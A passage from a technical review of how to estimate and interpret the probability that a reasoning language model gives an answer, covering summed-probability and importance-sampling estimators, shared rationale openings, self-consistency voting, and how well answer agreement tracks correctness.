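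To reduce the estimation error faster, Zhou and colleagues add up the probabilities of the different texts that the model has written:

P̂(y) = Σ p(z,y|x), over the distinct sampled rationales z that end in y.

Each text enters the sum once, however often it appears, so this avoids the double counting described earlier. If the model had only a few possible rationales, the sum would soon include them all and give P(y) exactly. The theorem says that the error shrinks exponentially, in proportion to powers of

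(1 − P(y)/k)^n,

where k is the number of rationales that lead to y. The derivation treats these k rationales as equally probable.

The speed depends almost entirely on k. The table shows the average estimate of P(A) = 0.692 from 64 runs.

| Rationales that lead to A | Average estimate of P(A) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.685 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 |
| 1 million | 0.00003 |
| 10^30 | 3 × 10^−29 |

Counting the answers from the same 64 runs gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.058. Even two plausible continuations at each of 100 positions produce more than 10^30 rationales. The convergence is formally exponential, but observing it would take on the order of k runs.

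The proof also assumes that all the sampled rationales are different. Zhou and colleagues consider this realistic, and for long rationales it is, but the lack of repeats also means that the sum is far from complete. The sum approaches P(y) only once most new runs repeat rationales that the model has already written. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that convergence slows when the probabilities are very small, and they add a pruning step for this reason.

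The method still works poorly for long texts when some rationales are more probable than others, because even the most probable one is usually extremely improbable. If the tokens of a 1,000-token rationale have an average log-probability of −0.1, the whole text has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44. The sum is still a guaranteed lower bound on P(y). To check how useful the bound is, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the distinct texts for all answers and subtract the total from 1, which gives the probability that the sample has not covered.

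In the experiments, the full method combined the sum with pruning, which fits two overlapping distributions to the rationales' probabilities and discards most of the rationales in the lower-probability group. The table shows how many samples InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B needed to match the best accuracy of a plain vote.

| Benchmark | Plain vote | Sum alone | Sum with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64 | 32 | 32 |
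| MathOdyssey | 112 | 112 | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| AIME | 128 | 64 | 48 |

The full method saved 50% to 71%. The sum alone saved nothing on two benchmarks, and its AIME entry corresponds to 9.0% accuracy, slightly below the vote's 9.4%. Much of the saving therefore came from discarding rationales, which changes the target just as giving them zero weight would.

The experiments also probably did not use the theorem's probabilities. Scoring answers by the probability of their text gave 6% accuracy and an 89% calibration error on AIME, which implies an average confidence of about 95%. The product of hundreds of token probabilities could hardly be that high, but their geometric mean could. Summing such similar weights is close to taking an ordinary vote. The results support using the method to choose answers, but not reading its scores as marginal probabilities.

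### Drawing rationales from another distribution

Importance sampling does estimate the marginal. It uses the weights p(z|x)/q(z) introduced earlier, but here the evaluator chooses q(z) so that the informative rationales appear more often:

P̂(y) = (1/n) Σ_i [p(z_i|x)/q(z_i)] p(y|x,z_i).

When we average over q, the factor q(z) cancels, which leaves P(y).

Sampling from q can require far fewer rationales when the answer is rare. In the earlier example, one rationale in 1,000 gives answer y a probability of 0.9 and all others give it 0.0001. Ordinary averaging needed about 81,000 rationales for a relative error of 10%. If q produces the unusual rationale half the time, that rationale's weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and an ordinary rationale's weight is 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The two kinds then contribute 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018 and 1.998 × 0.0001, or about 0.0002, which average to the correct value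 of about 0.001. About 64 rationales now give the same precision.

This works because q changes a single choice. If q differs from the model at every token, the weights multiply along the text. Suppose the model has two equally likely continuations at each position, but q gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The average squared weight per token is

0.5²/0.55 + 0.5²/0.45 = 1.0101,

and for L tokens it is 1.0101^L. This is roughly the number of rationales from q that are worth one from the model.

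| Tokens | Rationales from q worth one from the model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 11,394 | 5 × 10^49 |

Many tokens in real text are almost certain under both distributions, so L should count only the positions where more than one token is plausible. A reasoning model's rationale may still contain hundreds of such positions.

In theory the weights average 1, but for a 1,000-token rationale a typical weight is about 0.007, and a few extremely rare rationales with huge weights bring the average up. Most samples contain none of these rationales, so the estimate is far too low. This failure is easy to miss because the estimate may still look stable. An evaluator should check that the weights average close to 1. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights makes the estimated probabilities add up to one, but the largest weight can still dominate the result.

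A safer version controls only the opening of the rationale. In the earlier example, half of all runs open with algebra and half with trial and error. The probability of A is 0.884 after algebra and 0.50 after trial and error. If the evaluator can read the probabilities of the openings, they can assign exactly half the runs to each. This removes the variance due to the choice of opening, so the variance of a counted answer falls from 0.213 to 0.176. The estimate remains unbiased and needs 17% fewer runs for the same precision.

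### Reusing the opening of a rationale

Another way to save tokens is to write the first part of a rationale once and sample several endings. The endings are independent of each other given the opening, but they all inherit whatever the opening made likely. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, analyse this with a formula from the statistics of clustered data. If ρ is the correlation between two runs that share an opening, n of them are worth

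n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Here ρ is the share of a counted answer's variance that comes from the opening. In the example with two openings, it is 0.037/0.213 = 0.17, so a million endings from one opening give a less precise estimate than six independent runs. Their average converges to 0.884 or 0.50, depending on the opening, rather than to the overall average of 0.692. An error bar that treated the endings as independent would be far too small.

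Sharing is harmless when it covers only the question, since every run starts from the same question. The evaluator can also share openings without bias by drawing many fresh ones and sampling a few endings from each. Suppose the opening takes up half the tokens. Two rationales with the same opening then use as many tokens as 1.5 separate ones, and in the example this design reaches the same precision with 12% fewer tokens than fully independent runs. If half the variance came from the opening, it would need 12.5% more tokens. The evaluator should calculate the standard error from the averages for each opening.

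The same formula applies when runs share a question and the claim is about a whole benchmark. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its leading answer in more than half of runs on AIME problems. When they tested each problem separately, they certified this for 24% of problems, although the leading answer's average share across the benchmark was below one half. When they combined evidence across problems, they did not certify the claim. Certifying some problems is therefore weak evidence of the model's average consistency.

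### What repeated sampling still gains on recent models

As models improve, repeated sampling has fewer mistakes to correct on easy benchmarks. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models, using another model to combine the rationales instead of a plain vote. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98% of the time with one rationale, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 20 rationales raised the accuracy of the smaller Flash-Lite model by 0.4 percentage points.

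Loo evaluated Flash-Lite on only 250 items, so a difference of 0.4 points is a single question. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell slightly beyond 15 rationales, which Loo attributes to noise from additional wrong rationales. This is weak evidence that more votes do harm, because there were so few items and a model did the combining. The finding that gains are small is more convincing, since a model that is already right 98% of the time can improve by at most two points. Voting can still help a lot where one run is less reliable, as it did for Qwen3-8B in the experiments by Arzhantsev and colleagues.

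These results concern accuracy, but an evaluator may need repeated runs even when they don't improve the answer. The measurements by Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe imply that Claude Haiku 4.5's leading answer accounted for about 98% of runs on GSM8K but only about 42% on AIME. A second run would therefore usually give the same answer as the first on GSM8K, but usually not on AIME.

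## Is the marginal the right number to want?

An evaluator may want to know how often the model will give an answer when it reasons afresh, what it would say without reasoning, or how likely the answer is to be true. The marginal probability measures the first, and the direct probability measures the second. Neither is by definition the probability that the answer is true, so an evaluator can know the marginal exactly and still not know whether the answer is right. Researchers nevertheless often treat agreement among sampled answers as the probability that the answer is true.

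### Frequency and truth

In the running example, A is either right or wrong, so a probability that an answer is right has to describe a group of questions. The marginal can serve as that probability if it is well calibrated on the group.

Sampling alone can't establish that the marginal is the right number to want. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats the model's probability of giving an answer as a proxy for correctness only when the answer distribution reflects the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. More runs don't make this condition more likely to hold. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement in place of missing correctness labels and finds that it tracks correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

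The marginal probability of A changes with the temperature, as shown earlier, but the evidence for A does not. At most one of the resulting numbers can therefore be the right degree of confidence in A, so how often a model answers A can differ from how likely A is to be true.

### Why averaging over steps can bring a model closer to the truth

We still have good reason to expect the marginal to beat the direct probability on some questions. Prystawski and colleagues give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of Paris. A model trained on such pages may do better if it first writes "Paris".

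In general, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B|A).

A model trained on examples of A with B and B with C, but never A with C, can estimate both factors on the right. Sampling values of B and averaging the resulting probabilities of C approximates the sum, just as averaging over rationales approximates the marginal.

In 2023, Prystawski and colleagues proved that this average is less biased than a direct estimate for an idealised learner. They made the following assumptions:

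- The variables form a chain, in which each variable depends only on the one before it.
- Each training example shows two neighbouring variables, and every neighbouring pair is equally common.
- The learner finds the distribution q that minimises H(p,q) + H(u,q), where p is the distribution of the training data and u is uniform. H is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over draws from the first distribution. The second term pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities.
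- The probabilities that link two variables add up to one over the values of the later variable, as they always do, and also over the values of the earlier one.

For neighbouring variables, this learner's estimate is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform probability. For variables that never appear together, its direct estimate is just the uniform probability, 1/m, where m is the number of possible values.

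A small invented case shows the effect. Let A, B and C be yes/no variables, where B matches A 90% of the time and C matches B 90% of the time. If A is "yes", the true probability that C is "yes" is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Suppose the learner's estimates for neighbours are nine parts truth and one part uniform. It then believes that neighbours match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and averaging over B gives

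0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76.

The direct estimate is 0.50, so averaging reduces the error from 0.32 to 0.06. The advantage shrinks as the chain grows, because the averaged estimate's weight on the true probability falls from 0.9 for one link to 0.81 for two and 0.35 for ten. The averaged estimate is still less biased than the direct estimate at any length, unless the true probability is uniform.

The theorem covers only bias, so it doesn't guarantee that an average of a few samples is accurate. It also assumes that the learner reasons through all the intermediate variables in order, but a language model has to choose its own steps.

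The experiment with small transformers described earlier tested whether the result carries over to less tidy conditions. Prystawski and colleagues generated 100 random networks of variables (Bayes nets) and kept the ten with the strongest relationships between the pairs they planned to keep apart. They trained a separate model on each network and tested it on 25 such pairs, with ten samples per estimate. Averaging beat direct prediction when the training data showed neighbourhoods of related variables, and it worked almost equally well whether the model chose the intermediate variables or the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

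Reasoning brought little or no benefit in several other conditions:

- When each training sample showed nearly all the variables, the two methods were about equally accurate.
- When the researchers took the neighbourhoods from a different network, variables that appeared together had little to do with each other. The models then had no reliable steps to chain, and their estimates stayed close to the overall frequency of each value.
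- When the intermediate variables were irrelevant to the pair, the estimates were no better than direct ones.
- When a pair had appeared together in local training data, the direct estimate was already almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004.

The estimates after reasoning were better than the direct ones with more than three samples, but worse with only one or two, because the intermediate values varied so much. A single rationale can therefore give a less accurate estimate than no rationale, even on questions where averaging over rationales is more accurate than either.

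### Later tests on large models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a similar test on much larger models. They trained GPT-4o and three smaller models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. All four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in a written chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The models could combine the facts without writing anything down if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

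This fits the theory well, but other results limit its scope. Balesni and colleagues found that models could also combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training, although the two had never appeared together. Newer models are better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, correctly answered 60% of questions that combine two known facts and 34% of those that combine three. As models improve at such questions, the gap between direct and marginal probabilities may narrow.

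Reasoning also helps with questions that don't need several steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that it improved recall of single facts, and that questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when its rationale was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra computation rather than the content of the steps, though recalling related facts contributed more.

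*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking improved recall more where direct recall was weaker. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. The direct probability is therefore likely to understate what a model can recall with thinking about obscure subjects.

All these studies of large models count correct answers. They support the claim that reasoning often brings a model closer to the truth, but they don't test, as the 2023 experiment did, whether averaged probabilities match known true ones. Gekhman and colleagues also found that rationales containing false facts were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

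### Errors that most rationales share

Averaging removes the random differences between rationales but keeps any error they share. In the chain example, suppose the model had wrongly learned that C matches B only 20% of the time. Averaging over B would then give 0.86 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.28. The true value is 0.82, so the direct estimate of 0.50 would be closer, and more samples would only bring the average closer to 0.28. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that further sampling can reduce variability while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged.

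Voting can then make a model less accurate. If B is correct in the running example, a single run is right 31% of the time, but a vote over 25 runs is right only 2.2% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. With 64 runs per question, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger. The table shows how often the most common answer was correct.

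| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

An evaluator who treated agreement as the probability that an answer is correct would expect at least 75% in the bottom row. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because the model was barely better than guessing and only 35 questions fell in its top group. Both models are also small and predate the current generation of reasoning models.

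*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem in a larger model. It used 265,000 samples from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course to compare agreement over 50 runs with correctness for three models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 had agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were slightly more accurate overall.

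The 48% figure has several limitations. Participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the model versions, although Ding later reproduced the higher agreement at equal accuracy on 48 questions with fixed versions. Some questions may have faulty answer keys. More importantly for the marginal, the figure comes from a condition that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When participants did ask for it, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate at high agreement was 28%, compared with 39% when they did not. In Ding's data, agreement after reasoning is therefore a better sign that an answer is correct than agreement without it, though still not a good one.

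Agreement on multiple-choice questions can also come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content across all orders for only 35% of the questions. The test had only 48 questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. An evaluator can average over option orders as well as rationales, but this gives the marginal for a different procedure, which shuffles the options before each run.

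Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. On SciQ, a science test, larger Qwen and Llama models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds.

Measures based on the entropy of sampled answers could hardly distinguish self-consistent errors, which stay the same across samples, from correct answers. Such measures are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The low value follows almost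 directly from the definition, since entropy measures variation between samples and the researchers selected errors that had none. It therefore shows which errors the method misses but doesn't measure how well the method works overall.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of a reasoning mode on repeated errors, which Bahuguna, Ding, and Tan and colleagues did not do. The study used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with thinking on or off using the same parameters. It also included four other models and collected 74,944 samples in total. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times.

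Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and n_a of them are answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If four of six wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.47. If all six are different, the index is 0. The table shows the average index over questions with at least two wrong answers. AMC and AIME consist of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

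| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-32B, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with thinking on. If thinking had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only two sets of parameters. Four of the ten differences are also individually compatible with zero, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

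Since models make fewer errors with thinking on, the two averages cover different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where each mode produced at least two errors, leaving out one case with too few questions. In all nine remaining cases, wrong answers still matched each other more often with thinking on.

As in the earlier experiment with Qwen3-8B, however, the model did not answer immediately when thinking was turned off. It still wrote an average of 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem and 5,005 per AIME problem. The result therefore shows how a longer reasoning phase changes the marginal distribution, not how the marginal differs from the direct distribution.

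Thinking also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were correct. The share fell in all ten comparisons, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A vote is most likely to fail on these questions. More concentrated errors should make a vote less useful on them, but there are fewer of them, and Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel.

On MATH-500, going from one run to a vote over eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for the four models with reasoning on and for the four without. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points with reasoning on, compared with 3.5 without, because the reasoning models had far fewer errors left to correct.

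Direct evidence that concentrated errors harm the vote is weak. On questions where some but fewer than half of the runs were correct, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. Reasoning models had so few of these questions that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Confidence after a rationale does not repair the vote

If many rationales share an error, the conditional probability might still show which runs to trust. Althoubi tested this by weighting votes with one signal from each of six groups (including answer log-probability, rationale length and agreement), and with all six combined. Testing these seven weightings on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain vote over eight runs. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five reached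 the 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

Weighting left the outcome unchanged in 98.5% of cases, so the tests had little chance of detecting a small benefit. The average improvement was 0.6 percentage points on AIME (90 problems) and 0.15 on MATH-500 (500 problems). This result doesn't rule out the savings that Taubenfeld and colleagues found with other signals, but it makes a large and general benefit unlikely.

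The conditional probability did especially poorly. In the combined score for Qwen3-8B, answer log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with it on. So with thinking on, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong when the other signals were equal. For Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 and −0.379. The score also includes agreement and four other signals, so a negative weight doesn't mean that log-probability alone would tend to rank wrong answers above correct ones. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, likelihood after a rationale still ranked answers somewhat better than chance.

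Bahuguna's measurements help explain why the conditional probability adds so little to a vote. When a run of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer to a question, it typically still made its own answer hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next option. Across all questions, very large margins were somewhat more common for correct answers than for wrong ones (82.0% against 76.2%), but among runs on the same question there was no detectable difference. The conditional probability therefore helped slightly in predicting which questions the model could answer, but not in deciding which run to believe when two disagreed.

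In the test by Iwase and colleagues described earlier, the model rewrites the end of its rationale. This test did better, usually with an AUROC of about 0.7 within a question. Runs can therefore carry useful information about which answer is right, but extracting it requires more generation than reading one probability.

### Agreement still ranks answers well

Agreement can be badly calibrated and still rank right answers above wrong ones. In Althoubi's comparison, it ranked them well both with and without thinking, though slightly less well with the longer reasoning that thinking produces. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.918 with thinking and 0.952 without. On the other four benchmarks combined, the figures were 0.805 and 0.869. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

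*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares agreement among sampled answers with the confidence that models state in words. In four sets of results, each averaged over several models, agreement's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, rose with the number of samples and reached between 0.71 and 0.90. Combining agreement with stated confidence raised the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.94, so even a precise estimate of the marginal leaves out some of the information that stated confidence provides about whether an answer is correct.

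Some confidence signals score poorly mainly because of the test. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses will sometimes be right, and no measure of its confidence can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi calculates the resulting limit by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses with equal probability among the options. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable GPQA Diamond answers, which corresponds to knowing 18.1% of the answers and guessing the rest. Under that assumption, the highest possible AUROC is 0.735, so the observed 0.605 is less poor than it looks.

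How much to trust high agreement depends heavily on the task. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found, with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, that rare answers were nearly always wrong, very frequent answers were reliable, and those in between were ambiguous. On GPQA Diamond, whose wrong options are designed to be plausible, even very frequent answers were often wrong.

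The share of errors that have high agreement is also easy to confuse with the error rate among high-agreement answers. Bahuguna cites a study of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which 60% of errors occurred at a consistency of 0.8 or more across rewordings of a question. The models answered about 90% of questions correctly, so these errors made up about 6% of all answers. If nearly all the correct answers were equally consistent, about one in 16 highly consistent answers was wrong.

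### Choosing the number

The marginal is the right number for predicting what a reasoning model will do, including how often it will make a particular mistake or show a harmful behaviour. This use doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are true.

The direct probability is the right number to use if the model will answer without reasoning, or if the evaluator wants to measure what reasoning changes. It can also be an estimate of the truth that takes little compute for simple associations the model has often seen in training, as in the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues. An evaluator should check this on questions with known answers, because Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning can help even with single facts.

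The conditional probability is appropriate when the rationale is part of what is being studied. For example, an evaluator may want to know how editing a step changes the answer, or how a model responds to reasoning that a user supplies. The conditional probability is also the quantity to average over rationales or over benchmark questions.

An evaluator who wants the probability that an answer is true should normally start with agreement after reasoning, then measure how often answers at each level of agreement are correct on similar questions with known answers. In Ding's GPQA data, an agreement of 0.8 or more from GPT-4.1 would mean a probability of about 0.52. This correction has to be fitted separately for each model and task. When Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score on Gemma-3 and applied it to Olmo-3, the calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on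 Olmo-3 itself.

Without known answers, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the model's own samples, such as a calculation, a document or a second model. Tan and colleagues detected self-consistent errors better by training a classifier on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answers. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. But in Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 GPQA questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance. The two figures don't conflict, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions with one especially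 tempting wrong answer.
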